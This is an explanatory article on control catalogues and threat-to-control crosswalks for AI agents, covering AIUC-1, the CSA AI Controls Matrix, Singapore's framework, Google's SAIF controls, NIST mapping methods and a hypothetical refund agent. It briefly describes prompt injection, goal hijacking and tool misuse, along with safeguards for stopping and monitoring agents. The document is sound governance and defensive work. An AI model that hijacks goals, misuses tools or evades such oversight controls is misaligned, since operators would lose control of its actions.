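# Checking AI safety control catalogues for gaps between threats and safeguards

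## What is a control catalogue for AI agents, and what counts as a gap in it?

A control catalogue is a published list of safeguards for an organisation to put in place, grouped into sections. Each entry, or control, describes one safeguard, such as a limit on what a program may do or a regular review of its alerts. A control's owner is the team, company or role that has to carry it out. Organisations have long used such lists to secure ordinary computer systems, and companies, industry bodies and governments now publish them for AI agents too. Some catalogues are control standards, meaning an auditor can check an organisation against them.

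An organisation that meets every entry in a control catalogue still does not know whether the catalogue contains enough controls. That is hard to judge when a safeguard is spread over several sections, because each owner sees only part of it.

### Agents, risk lists and catalogues

An AI agent is a program that can take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and sells insurance for them, proposed a definition in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It defines an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose actions, put them in order and carry them out. The agent often acts through tools, which are functions of other systems that it can call, such as a payment service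 or a customer database. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents similarly but adds limited human supervision and treats several agents working together as a separate case.

AIUC also defines the agentic system as everything through which the agent operates: the model, its instructions and memory, the tools, the permissions and the people who oversee it. Most safeguards sit somewhere in this wider system, so testing the model alone cannot show whether a given deployment is under control. The stakes also differ from those of a chatbot. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that developers can correct a static model's mistake when they next retrain it, whereas an agent's wrong action may already have triggered other actions in connected systems.

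A risk list sets out what can go wrong. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community of security specialists, published one for agents in December 2025 with help from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its ten entries include hijacking of the agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools and abuse of its identity and privileges. The list also suggests mitigations, so the distinction between a risk list and a control catalogue is not sharp. Still, a control is something an organisation can comply with or fail to comply with, such as "log all tool calls", whereas "tool misuse" only names a risk.

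*Threats & Controls*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends that authors look at what a technology can do, then identify the threats to those capabilities, and only then write controls. It also notes that organisations quite often write the controls first, from experience, and add threats later to justify them. This makes gaps harder to find. If the authors chose each threat because a control already addressed it, every threat on the list will have a control, but that doesn't show the list is complete, because a danger nobody had thought of would be missing from both the threats and the controls.

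### Five catalogues and who carries them out

AIUC-1 is a control standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force under six principles: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Accountability has 15 requirements and society has two, both on misuse by people who want to cause serious harm.

Each requirement is about a sentence long, with more specific controls beneath it, sorted into those an organisation should have and those it may have. For requirement D003, which concerns unsafe tool calls, AIUC lists configuration that sets which tools the agent may use, limits on the rate or size of transactions, records of the calls and, as a supplement, human approval for sensitive actions. D004 adds tests of the tool calls by outside experts at least every three months.

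AIUC updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for it. Early in 2026, for example, AIUC merged its requirements on change approvals and transparency reports into two others. Any statement about what AIUC-1 covers therefore needs a date.

The company that offers the agent must carry out the requirements, and it largely decides which of its teams does what. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, finds this arrangement troubling because AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He compares it to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that an insurer loses money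 when a certified agent causes losses. This is a real incentive, but it covers only the losses that AIUC insures.

AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment, and that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC may not remain the only organization offering such certificates. In October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, had joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

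The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is far larger and covers cloud-based AI systems in general. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026); the first version had 243. The fields for each entry in the first version include ownership, type of control, stage of the system's life and category of threat, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

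The Alliance also writes guidance for particular roles. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), for example, is for companies that build applications on top of a model. Its first domain, on audit, covers management duties rather than technical barriers. The company writes an audit policy, brings in independent assessors at least once a year and keeps a plan for correcting what they find. The Alliance is also preparing an annex to the matrix as part of its work on agents. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) lists validation protocols for the last quarter of 2026, pilot assessments for the first half of 2027 and entries in a public registry for the second half of that year.

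GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, arranges its list by risk instead. The December 2025 version of its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025) has 46 risks and 108 controls, with the controls listed under the risks they address. Some controls appear under several risks. Human approval before high-impact actions, for example, is listed under untrusted models, poorly aligned models and models that are not capable enough. Other risks have few controls, and the risk from tools that accept unchecked input has only one, which is to treat all tool output as untrusted. A risk with no controls would be obvious in this layout, but a reader can't tell from it whether the controls listed for a risk are enough. The entries also have no field for an owner, so the organisation that adopts the framework has to assign owners itself.

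Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is short by comparison, with 24 controls in six groups. Google specifies whether "model creators", "model consumers" or both can implement each control. Three of the controls are specific to agents: user approval for actions, minimum permissions, and logs that let people inspect the agent's conduct. Google assigns all three to model consumers, the organisations that use a model in their products.

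NIST has no finished control catalogue for AI agents, but it plans to adapt Special Publication 800-53, its large catalogue for information systems of every kind, through overlays. Writing an overlay means picking controls from the main catalogue, modifying them where a technology brings its own risks, adding guidance and filling in values that the original left open. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026 under an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of federal agencies.) So far NIST has issued a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. Both agent overlays are still proposals and contain no control text to check.

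Guidelight published a standard in May 2026 for the agents that AI developers run inside their own companies.

These lists overlap, but they can differ in how strictly they require the same safeguard, such as human approval. Google wants the user to approve any action that alters the user's data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. GovTech reserves approval for high-impact actions, such as financial transactions, and leaves each organisation to define "high-impact". AIUC-1 makes approval for sensitive tools an optional supplement. A retailer that adopted all three would still have to decide which refunds need human approval.

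### The refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to read customer emails and issue refunds. The situation is ordinary enough that AIUC also used a wrongful refund to illustrate its controls for the Financial Stability Board. The retailer's catalogue has eight controls in four sections, and each section has one owner.

| Section | Owner | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Platform team | C1: give the agent only the minimum permissions. C2: revoke its credentials on request. |
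| Oversight | Operations | C3: have a human approve any refund above $500. C4: name a person who can stop the agent. |
| Monitoring | Security | C5: log all tool calls. C6: review alerts within 24 hours. |
| Suppliers | Procurement | C7: filter out instructions hidden in emails. C8: test model changes before use. |

The credentials in C2 are the digital keys the agent uses to log in to the payment service and other systems. C7 defends against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a command in text the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. Procurement is in charge of the filter and the model because both come from suppliers.

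The list is short, but most of its entries are similar to ones in published catalogues. C1 and C5 have similar entries in Google's controls for agents, C3 in GovTech's framework, and C7 and C8 in AIUC-1's requirements for input filtering and for tests before deployment.

Now suppose the agent starts granting $50 refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. Within an hour it issues 400, costing the retailer $20,000. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. Here the agent uses the right tool, and each refund is far below the $500 above which a person would have to approve it.

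### Threat, hazard, loss and gap

A threat is a way an attacker, an error or the agent itself could start a harmful course of events. Several threats could lead to the 400 refunds. A fraudster might get a hidden instruction past the filter, an employee might load the wrong returns policy, or a new version of the model might treat every complaint as true.

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system want to avoid, in this case losing the $20,000. If the incident became public, the retailer might also count the damage to its reputation as a loss.

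The hazard comes between the threat and the loss. It is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. In the example, the agent is issuing 400 wrongful $50 refunds an hour, all below the approval limit. The conditions are bad enough if nobody interrupts it and the retailer cannot get the money back. If a clerk had happened to notice and cut the agent off after ten refunds, the hazard would have been the same but the loss would have been only $500. The hazard is also the same whichever threat caused it. An analyst who starts from a list of attacks may miss it, since the wrong returns policy can cause it without an attacker.

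Published lists mix threats, hazards and losses. Google, for example, ties its controls to risks that include data poisoning, which is a threat in the sense used here; rogue actions, which are closer to a hazard; and the disclosure of sensitive data, which most organisations would call a loss. This mixing does little harm when a team is only looking for ideas, but it causes trouble when someone counts how many "risks" have a control, because a control that stops one threat may leave open other routes to the same loss.

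A gap is a hazard that can still lead to a loss when the organisation meets every control in the catalogue as written. Failure to follow a control does not count as a gap. If the security team leaves alerts unattended for a week, it has broken C6, and an auditor can establish this by comparing the team's practice with the catalogue. To find a gap, someone has to compare the catalogue with the system and ask what could still happen if everybody followed every control. AIUC makes a related distinction between certification, which indicates conformity with given criteria, and assurance about one deployment, where an assessor also considers whether the controls suit the system.

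### Five kinds of gap

In the simplest kind of gap, no control exists for a threat. The retailer's agent presumably replies to customers, but none of the controls C1 to C8 covers what those replies contain. The agent could therefore send one customer's address to another even if every team did its job. This kind of gap is often easy to find by comparing the catalogue with a second one. For example, AIUC-1 has a requirement (A006) on leaks of personal data.

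A control may also exist without an owner. This is a gap rather than neglect, because every team can carry out the controls assigned to it while the unassigned one remains undone. Google's list allows for this: for 15 of its 24 controls, it says that both model creators and model consumers can implement them, but doesn't require either to do so.

Some controls are optional or out of scope. AIUC marks several requirements of AIUC-1 as optional, including human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and mechanisms for real-time intervention (C009). But its advice to the Financial Stability Board listed, among the outcomes to aim for, that staff can pause an agent or bring it to a safe state and that someone has tested whether this works. A company that leaves out C009 may well have a way to stop its agents, but its certificate is not evidence that it does.

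Scope raises the same problem at a larger scale. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. If the retailer had its refund agent certified and later added a second agent for exchanges, none of the controls the auditor checked would apply to the second agent.

A fourth kind of gap arises when a control acts too late or too weakly. Under AIUC-1, outside testers check tool calls at least every three months. If this were the only control, a fault that appeared the day after one test could last for most of a quarter. AIUC-1 has other controls that might catch it sooner, which is a reason to judge timing across the whole catalogue and not entry by entry. A control's wording can also make it weak. AIUC-1's two requirements on misuse say a company must "implement or document" guardrails, but documenting a guardrail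 does not stop an agent. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements because documentation alone can satisfy some of them.

In the last kind of gap, which is the hardest to see, each control works but the combination fails. Suppose the retailer's staff notice something odd while the agent is partway through a batch of emails. Operations promptly stops the agent, as C4 provides, and the platform team promptly revokes its credentials on request, as C2 provides. But the agent has just sent a payment and has not yet marked the email as settled. When operations restarts it the next morning with fresh credentials, it finds the email still open and pays a second time. The log that C5 prescribes records both payments correctly. An auditor checking each control would find C2, C4 and C5 in order, and rewording any one of them would not obviously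 have prevented the second payment. The retailer lacks a rule for how a stopped agent resumes its work, and that rule belongs to neither team's section of the catalogue.

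## What does a crosswalk between threats and controls show?

A common way to look for gaps in a control catalogue is to make a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one list to those of another. The retailer could match threats to its eight controls to see whether each threat has at least one safeguard. It could also match its controls to the requirements of AIUC-1 to see what its list lacks. Either table is quick to make, and an empty row is a good reason to worry. A row with a match is harder to interpret, because a match can mean anything from "this control stops the threat" to "this control concerns the same subject".

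### How analysts make a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out the method that NIST wants people to use when they map other documents to its own. It starts from the observation that many existing crosswalks record only that two entries are related. For example, a crosswalk might list a standard's control on identity governance as related to NIST's control on account management. The two might be equivalent, they might overlap, or one might be a precondition for the other, and the reader has to go back to both documents to find out which.

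Under the NIST method, the analyst first writes down who will use the crosswalk and why, what kinds of entries it compares, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it should be. The analyst then chooses a style of link, works through the pairs of entries and gives a reason for each link. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample and having other experts review it, since one person's matches may be biased or inconsistent.

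The simplest style records only that two entries are related. In a more informative style, based on set theory, the analyst treats each entry as a set of things to do and picks one of five relationships between the two sets. The examples below are variations on the retailer's controls.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, perhaps in other words | Log all tool calls | Record every call the agent makes to a tool |
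| Subset of | B has all of A and more | Log all payment calls | Log all tool calls |
| Superset of | A has all of B and more | Log all tool calls and keep the logs for a year | Log all tool calls |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | Log all tool calls and keep the logs for a year | Log all tool calls and review alerts within 24 hours |
| No relationship | No overlap | Log all tool calls | Test model changes before use |

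The analyst also has to state the basis of the comparison, which can be the wording of the two entries, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The two entries only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. Two analysts could therefore correctly record different relationships for the same pair.

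### Why two links do not make a third

Once someone has mapped catalogue A to B, and someone else has mapped B to C, it is tempting to work out the map from A to C without reading either document again. With "intersects" links this fails. Take one control from each of three catalogues:

- A: log all tool calls and keep the logs for a year.
- B: log all tool calls and review alerts within 24 hours.
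- C: review alerts within 24 hours and train the reviewers every year.

Two controls that each intersect with a third may or may not intersect with each other, so somebody has to compare them directly. For example, control A might intersect with control B because both require logging, and B with control C because both require a prompt review, while A and C have nothing in common. If C also required a year's storage of the logs, as A does, then A and C would intersect, but the recorded links from A to B and from B to C would be the same.

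Two links can imply a third if every comparison has the same basis. If A equals B, then A has the same relationship to C as B has. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. But if A is a subset of B and B only intersects with C, these links don't establish how A relates to C, because the part of B that overlaps with C may lie outside A.

Scarfone and colleagues find the same limit when converting between styles of link. Software can translate "equal", "subset of" and "superset of" into NIST's other main style, which records how one entry supports another, but it can't translate "intersects with" because that label doesn't specify what the overlap contains. They also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C.

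Large collections of crosswalks depend on chaining. The publisher of the Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, uses NIST's five relationships to map its catalogue to other documents. The publisher's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* lists 89 general frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the AI management standard ISO 42001, as well as dozens of US laws and regulations. Mapping each of the 89 frameworks to one central catalogue takes 89 crosswalks, while mapping every pair directly would take 3,916.

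Mapping frameworks through a central catalogue saves work, but it can make different rules look equivalent. Suppose the central catalogue has a control called "manage the agent's credentials". One framework requires a company to revoke credentials on request, and another requires it to change passwords every 90 days. Both rules are subsets of the central control, so they appear side by side in the table, but following one does nothing to satisfy the other.

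Secure Controls Framework also prefers matches by human experts to matches by language software. But it sells spreadsheets of its own mappings, and its objections to the software concern copyright and patents, not whether people or programs make fewer mistakes.

### From controls to threats

The five relationships are meant for entries of a similar kind. "Subset" and "superset" make little sense between a threat such as "hidden instructions in emails" and a control such as "filter out hidden instructions", because neither is a larger or smaller version of the other. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles cannot map the parts of a technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures. They ask anyone who needs a custom style to talk to NIST first.

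An analyst can get around the problem by turning the threat into an objective, such as "no instruction hidden in an email leads to a refund". The retailer's email filter, C7, supports that objective. In NIST's supporting style, the analyst can also label a control as an example of how to reach the objective, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. None of these labels shows whether all the controls together are enough. "Integral" means only that the objective can't be reached without the control.

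Suppose, then, that the retailer's analyst lists four threats and matches each one to every control that helps against it.

| Threat | Matched controls |
|---|---|
| T1: hidden instructions in emails | C3 (approval above $500), C5 (log tool calls), C6 (review alerts within 24 hours), C7 (filter emails) |
| T2: excess permissions | C1 (minimum permissions), C2 (revoke credentials on request) |
| T3: mistaken refunds | C3 (approval above $500), C4 (name a person who can stop the agent), C5 (log tool calls) |
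| T4: changed model behaviour | C8 (test model changes) |

Every threat has a control, and every control has a threat. The usual summary of such a table is its coverage:

coverage = listed threats with at least one matched control ÷ all listed threats

Here that is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%.

T3 has three controls, but the agent can still issue 400 wrongful $50 refunds in an hour. C3 applies only above $500. C5 records the refunds and C4 names someone who can stop the agent, but no control ensures that this person hears about them. C6 gives the security team 24 hours to review an alert, but nothing in the catalogue requires a run of small refunds to raise one. Even with an alert, an agent that kept refunding $20,000 an hour could pay out $480,000 before the review was due.

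Each match is correct, since human approval stops some wrongful refunds and a log helps staff find out what happened. But the analyst had no column for the size of the refunds, how quickly each control works or what has to happen before it can work. Adding more controls of the same kind to the row would not close the gap.

### What the percentage depends on

Coverage depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the retailer accepts a match only if the control can prevent or stop the harm before anyone notices a problem. The email filter meets this test for T1, minimum permissions for T2 and the tests of model changes for T4. No control meets it for T3, because the approval rule doesn't cover small refunds and the other two controls have no effect until somebody checks. Coverage therefore falls from 100% to 75% with no change to the catalogue.

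The coverage percentage depends just as much on the threat list. If the analyst splits T3 into "large mistaken refunds" and "small mistaken refunds", the approval rule covers the large ones and coverage rises to 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the analyst also splits T1 into instructions in an email's text and instructions in its attachments, and the filter handles both, coverage rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%. Neither split makes the retailer safer. Adding a threat that no control covers, such as "the agent restarts with a payment half finished", lowers the percentage even though it improves the analysis.

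Coverage scores for published frameworks also depend on how partial marks are counted. AI Era's wiki page *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026* rates seven frameworks against OWASP's ten agent risks, marking coverage as full, partial or none. On the first four risks (goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege, and the supply chain), the guidance of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gets one full mark and three partial ones. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gets three full marks and one partial one. If only full marks count, CoSAI covers 25% of these risks and ATLAS covers 75%. If partial marks count too, both cover 100%. A wiki is weak evidence about the frameworks themselves, but the same marks from an expert committee would produce the same percentages.

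OWASP's own material gets full marks in all four rows, which is no surprise, since the threats come from OWASP.

An empty cell can also be ambiguous. Scarfone and colleagues advise against exhaustive crosswalks in most cases, because a table full of tenuous links is not useful, and recommend recording the strongest direct relationships. A blank in such a table may mean that the analyst looked and found no link, or found one too weak to record. An explicit "no relationship" label rules out a weak link only in the set-theory style, where it means that the two entries do not overlap at all. In NIST's supporting style, the same label also covers pairs whose link is too weak to count.

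### OWASP's crosswalk to AIUC-1

For AI agents, the most useful published case so far is OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk between the ten agent risks and the AIUC-1 standard that came out on 25 May. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the ten risks, which OWASP drew up for agents that plan, act, coordinate and shape whole workflows. The AIUC-1 standard has a wider scope, which includes reliability and harm to society. The two lists overlap a good deal, but neither is a version of the other.

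The crosswalk can be read in both directions. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate can look up which agent risks its controls relate to, and a security team that works from the OWASP list can look up the AIUC-1 requirements for each risk. An analyst who starts from the risks may find one that no requirement addresses. Starting from the requirements, the analyst may find one that matches no listed risk, which could be superfluous or could respond to a danger that the list leaves out. For example, AIUC-1's requirement on hallucinations has no close counterpart among the OWASP risks, although a refund agent that invents a returns policy can lose the company money without any attacker. Scarfone and colleagues recommend checking both directions even when only one is needed, because the second check sometimes reveals links that the analyst missed.

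OWASP's gap analysis identifies eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. OWASP singles out five subjects:

- Agent identity, which broadly means that each agent has an identity and credentials of its own.
- Runtime containment, or limits on what an agent can reach while it is working.
- Architectural monitoring, which looks at how the parts of a system interact as well as at a single agent's output.
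- Supply chain attestation, or evidence of where a model or tool came from and whether anyone has altered it.
- Schema controls, which check that data passing between agents and tools has the expected form.

The phrase "new or expanded" covers two kinds of weakness. A missing requirement leaves an empty cell in the table, which anyone can find by counting. A requirement that needs expanding already exists, so it can appear as a match and raise the coverage figure. OWASP's reviewers had to read such requirements and judge whether they went far enough. These judgments may be the most valuable part of the document, because simple matching would not have produced them.

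Which of the eight areas are gaps for a particular company depends on its system. The retailer has a single agent, so it has little use for rules on messages between agents. But agent identity affects one of its existing controls, C2 ("revoke credentials"). If the agent shares its payment service account with the finance staff, the platform team cannot revoke the agent's credentials without locking out the staff too. The team may therefore hesitate to use C2, even though the retailer has ticked it as in place.

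Because AIUC revises its standard every quarter, the crosswalk also goes out of date quickly. The 15 July release came only seven weeks after it. A buyer who wants to know whether a certified agent still has a weakness in one of the eight areas should compare OWASP's analysis with the current text of AIUC-1 and the version named on the certificate.

### When one control fills many rows

Broad requirements can make a crosswalk look stronger than it is. For example, under requirement B006 of the AIUC-1 standard, an organisation must restrict the agent's access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives" (as quoted by LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI systems). This is relevant to goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of privileges and rogue agents, so an analyst could reasonably enter B006 in all four rows.

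D003, on unsafe tool calls, is similarly broad. *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, from the software vendor Aguardic, offers automated rules for it that detect unauthorised use of tools, block consequential actions that lack human approval, flag excessive rates of calls, prevent unauthorised transfers between systems, detect attempts to gain extra privileges and monitor the hours at which the agent operates. Each rule helps against a different problem, and readers cannot tell from a match to D003 which of these protections a company has in place. AIUC treats human approval under D003 as a supplement, so a crosswalk could match D003 to a threat that only human approval would stop, even though a certified company may not require that approval.

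When a few requirements account for many of the matches, the rows also depend on one another. Ten threats, each with B006 as its only match, would give 100% coverage from one safeguard, and a company that implemented it badly would lose its protection against all ten. A reader can check for this by finding, for each control, which rows would be empty if it failed. In the retailer's case, if C8 failed, no control would remain against a change in the model's behaviour. C3 and C5 each appear in two rows, which would be weaker without them but not empty.

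Scarfone and colleagues suggest making such tables more informative by putting the strongest relationships in one crosswalk and the weaker ones in another. This stops a remotely relevant control from counting as much as one that addresses the threat directly. To distinguish between the safeguards within a broad requirement, though, the analyst still has to match threats to the specific controls under it.

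### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) used a far longer threat list. It scored how well 16 security and governance frameworks cover 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The paper responds to a request for information from NIST.

They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then had a generative AI model reason like an attacker about each component and connection, and explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. For the first round of review, the paper describes one expert, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI, who checked whether the threats were technically sound and within scope. The researchers revised or removed those that failed. The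 final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, data leakage and the ways agents exploit each other's trust.

The method is quick and finds threats that a committee might overlook, but the list has some near-duplicates. One item covers interfaces that hide which tools an agent uses, and its examples include inline suggestions and chat windows. Hidden tool use in each of these also has a separate item, so a framework can gain or lose credit three times depending on whether it has good advice on the subject. The list is also restricted to threats specific to groups of agents, so a framework that scores badly could still serve a company with one agent quite well.

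Nguyen and colleagues scored every framework on every threat on a three-point scale and considered an average of 2 the minimum to expect. The threat list of the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the ten agent risks, ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage, and first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranked first for development and operation, so the best choice depends on the stage a company has reached. OWASP's material has full marks in the wiki's grid for the rows about its own risks, but in this study it covers about two thirds of a threat list that OWASP did not write.

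The weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of agents to behave differently when given the same task twice, with a mean score of 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. Data leakage came next, at 1.340. If the possible scores are 1, 2 and 3, as these figures suggest, then at least 77% of the scores for non-determinism and at least 66% of those for data leakage were the lowest possible. These results are more robust than the ranking of the frameworks. A few duplicates or doubtful judgments could change which framework comes first, but would hardly turn such low averages into good ones.

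Nguyen and colleagues' claim that no framework covers most of any single category is hard to reconcile with their own figures. If OWASP covers 65.3% of the 193 threats, it covers 126 of them. A framework that covered no more than half of each category could cover at most 96. On the ordinary meaning of coverage, then, OWASP must cover most of at least one category.

The claim could still be true if "coverage" has two meanings in the paper. Perhaps the 65.3% is OWASP's average score divided by the maximum of 3. The average would then be 1.96, just below the expected minimum of 2, and "majority coverage" might mean reaching that minimum within a category. For the claim to hold, OWASP would still need almost the same score in all nine categories. If the categories were equal in size and OWASP averaged 1.5 in one, the other eight would have to average slightly more than 2. This calculation would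 also give 33% coverage to a framework that got the lowest mark for every threat. Readers need to know how the 65.3% was calculated before they compare it with a coverage figure from another study.

The study also reports five threats that none of the 16 frameworks covers. These are more useful than the percentages to someone writing a control catalogue, because they are specific threats to check and, if real, to find controls for. An AI model proposed the threats, so catalogue writers should check that each one is real before writing a control for it.

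### What crosswalks are good for

Crosswalks remain popular for good reasons, including how little effort they take. Secure Controls Framework points out that a person can carry out NIST's method with pencil and paper. The retailer's table would take an afternoon, whereas a detailed study of how the agent, the payment service and the staff interact would take much longer. The table is worth an afternoon for a company with no systematic overview of its controls.

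Crosswalks are easy to repeat. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* describes a free, open-source collection of 67 mapping files between lists of AI risks and other frameworks. Software uses the data to generate a gap report for each of 20 frameworks, so the maintainers can produce new reports whenever a list changes. They cannot automate the judgment behind a match in the same way, and a wrong match will reappear in every report until someone corrects it. The collection also includes 25 sets of runnable tests linked to OWASP's entries. These improve on a bare table because a test can provide evidence that a safeguard works against a particular attack, while a match only identifies the safeguard to test.

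Crosswalks help auditors because companies often have to satisfy several standards at once. If a control in one standard equals or contains a control in another, evidence for the first can serve for both, at least where the two apply to the same system. An "intersects" link means that some evidence may be reusable and some will be missing. Scarfone and colleagues add that making a crosswalk often reveals ambiguous wording, duplicate entries and differences in detail, which a standard's editors can correct in the next version. Security analysts can also attach the entries to an attack tree, a diagram of the routes by which an attacker could reach a goal.

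Crosswalks are most useful for finding empty rows, and a second catalogue can add rows the first analyst missed. If the retailer matched AIUC-1's specific controls to its own, it would find that D003 includes limits on the rate or size of transactions. The retailer's approval rule covers size, but none of C1 to C8 limits the rate. A cap of 20 refunds an hour would have limited the first hour's loss to $1,000 instead of $20,000.

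The double payment after a restart is harder to find this way, because the retailer would need a second list that happened to include a rule for resuming interrupted work. Without such a list, its analyst could match every entry correctly and still miss the problem.

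## Can an organisation meet every clause and still be exposed?

A crosswalk compares a catalogue with another list, but an auditor can also read the catalogue alone, line by line, and ask what could still go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what it says. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues did this for three US security standards in *Compliance Cautions* (2020) and found 148 problems. The standards were not about AI, but organisations had worked under them for roughly 10 to 20 years, so people who applied them could say which weaknesses had caused trouble in practice.

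### How the audit worked

The first standard, Publication 1075 of the Internal Revenue Service, applies to government agencies that receive federal tax data. The second, PCI DSS, is the payment card industry's standard for businesses that handle card data. The third, CIP 007-6, is one of the electric grid standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which can fine a company up to $1 million a day.

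Six researchers with an average of 14 years in digital security carried out the audit, assuming perfect compliance. All six read the tax standard, four read the grid standard and three read the card standard. Each worked alone and logged the exact phrase that caused concern. The others then recorded whether they had found the same issue and whether they agreed with it, and the team dropped any issue that they did not all agree on. They looked for controls that can lead to "sub-optimal security conditions when implemented as written". This includes more than gaps, since a control can be poor without leaving a route to a loss.

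The team measured its agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In *How to Hack Compliance*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues tabulated the researchers' judgements with a row for each control and a column for each researcher, entering 1 for "concern" and 0 for "no concern". Alpha, a measure of agreement, was about 0.8 for all three standards, so the researchers disagreed about a fifth as often as they would have by chance. Experienced readers can therefore find the same problems independently. However, the researchers felt they lacked the compliance expertise to judge alone whether those problems matter in practice.

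The team asked four experts whether the issues occurred in practice. Two were compliance officials at New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for 143 city departments and agencies. One worked for a member organisation of the card industry's standards council, and one had helped write many of the grid standards. Experts confirmed an issue if they had seen it or its consequences in a real organisation, and called it plausible if it could occur elsewhere. The New York officials had administrator access and could search their network for the problems.

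| Standard | Controls | Issues | High or extremely high risk | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 73% of the issues they saw, but this figure can't be applied to all 148. To keep the survey short, the team showed them 25 of the 28 issues in the top two risk classes and only 24 of the other 120. The rate also differed widely between the standards, and the grid expert confirmed only one issue out of nine. He had helped write the standards and may have been inclined to defend them. He also knew the companion documents, which the researchers had deliberately left out, and he said controls elsewhere in the family of standards made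 several issues less likely to cause harm.

The three rejections are weaker than they look. The New York officials rejected two issues because the city does more than the tax standard requires. For example, it encrypts entire tax records, which protects the names of spouses and dependants, which the standard's definition of personal information omits. An agency that did only what the standard requires would still have the problem. The grid expert rejected a suspected loophole for software patches, but he agreed that a component without a supplier would very likely stay unpatched.

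### Four root causes

Under-defined processes, which omit a step that security depends on, account for 76 of the 148 issues. For example, the tax standard requires an inventory of devices but doesn't require anyone to compare it with a list of authorised devices. An organisation could meet that requirement and still record an attacker's machine as legitimate.

Another 45 are data vulnerabilities, where following the text can itself expose data. The tax standard has instructions for restoring a system from a backup after an attack, but none for checking the backup first, so technicians may reinstall whatever the attacker left behind. This is also a missing step, so the two largest classes partly overlap.

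The team found 24 ambiguous specifications. The card standard requires companies to correct weaknesses found in a penetration test (a staged attack on their own systems), but gives no deadline and doesn't specify who must do it. An assessor told the researchers that companies often delay the repairs and then assign one or two people to them for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

The remaining three controls are unenforceable. For instance, the tax standard's physical protections include badges and guards, which hardly anyone working from home can provide.

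Some controls weaken security. The tax standard requires regular password changes, which lead people to write their new passwords down near their desks. The card standard adds audit checks for companies that use automated monitoring on their wireless networks, so a company can avoid failing those checks by not using it. A crosswalk would record both controls as matches.

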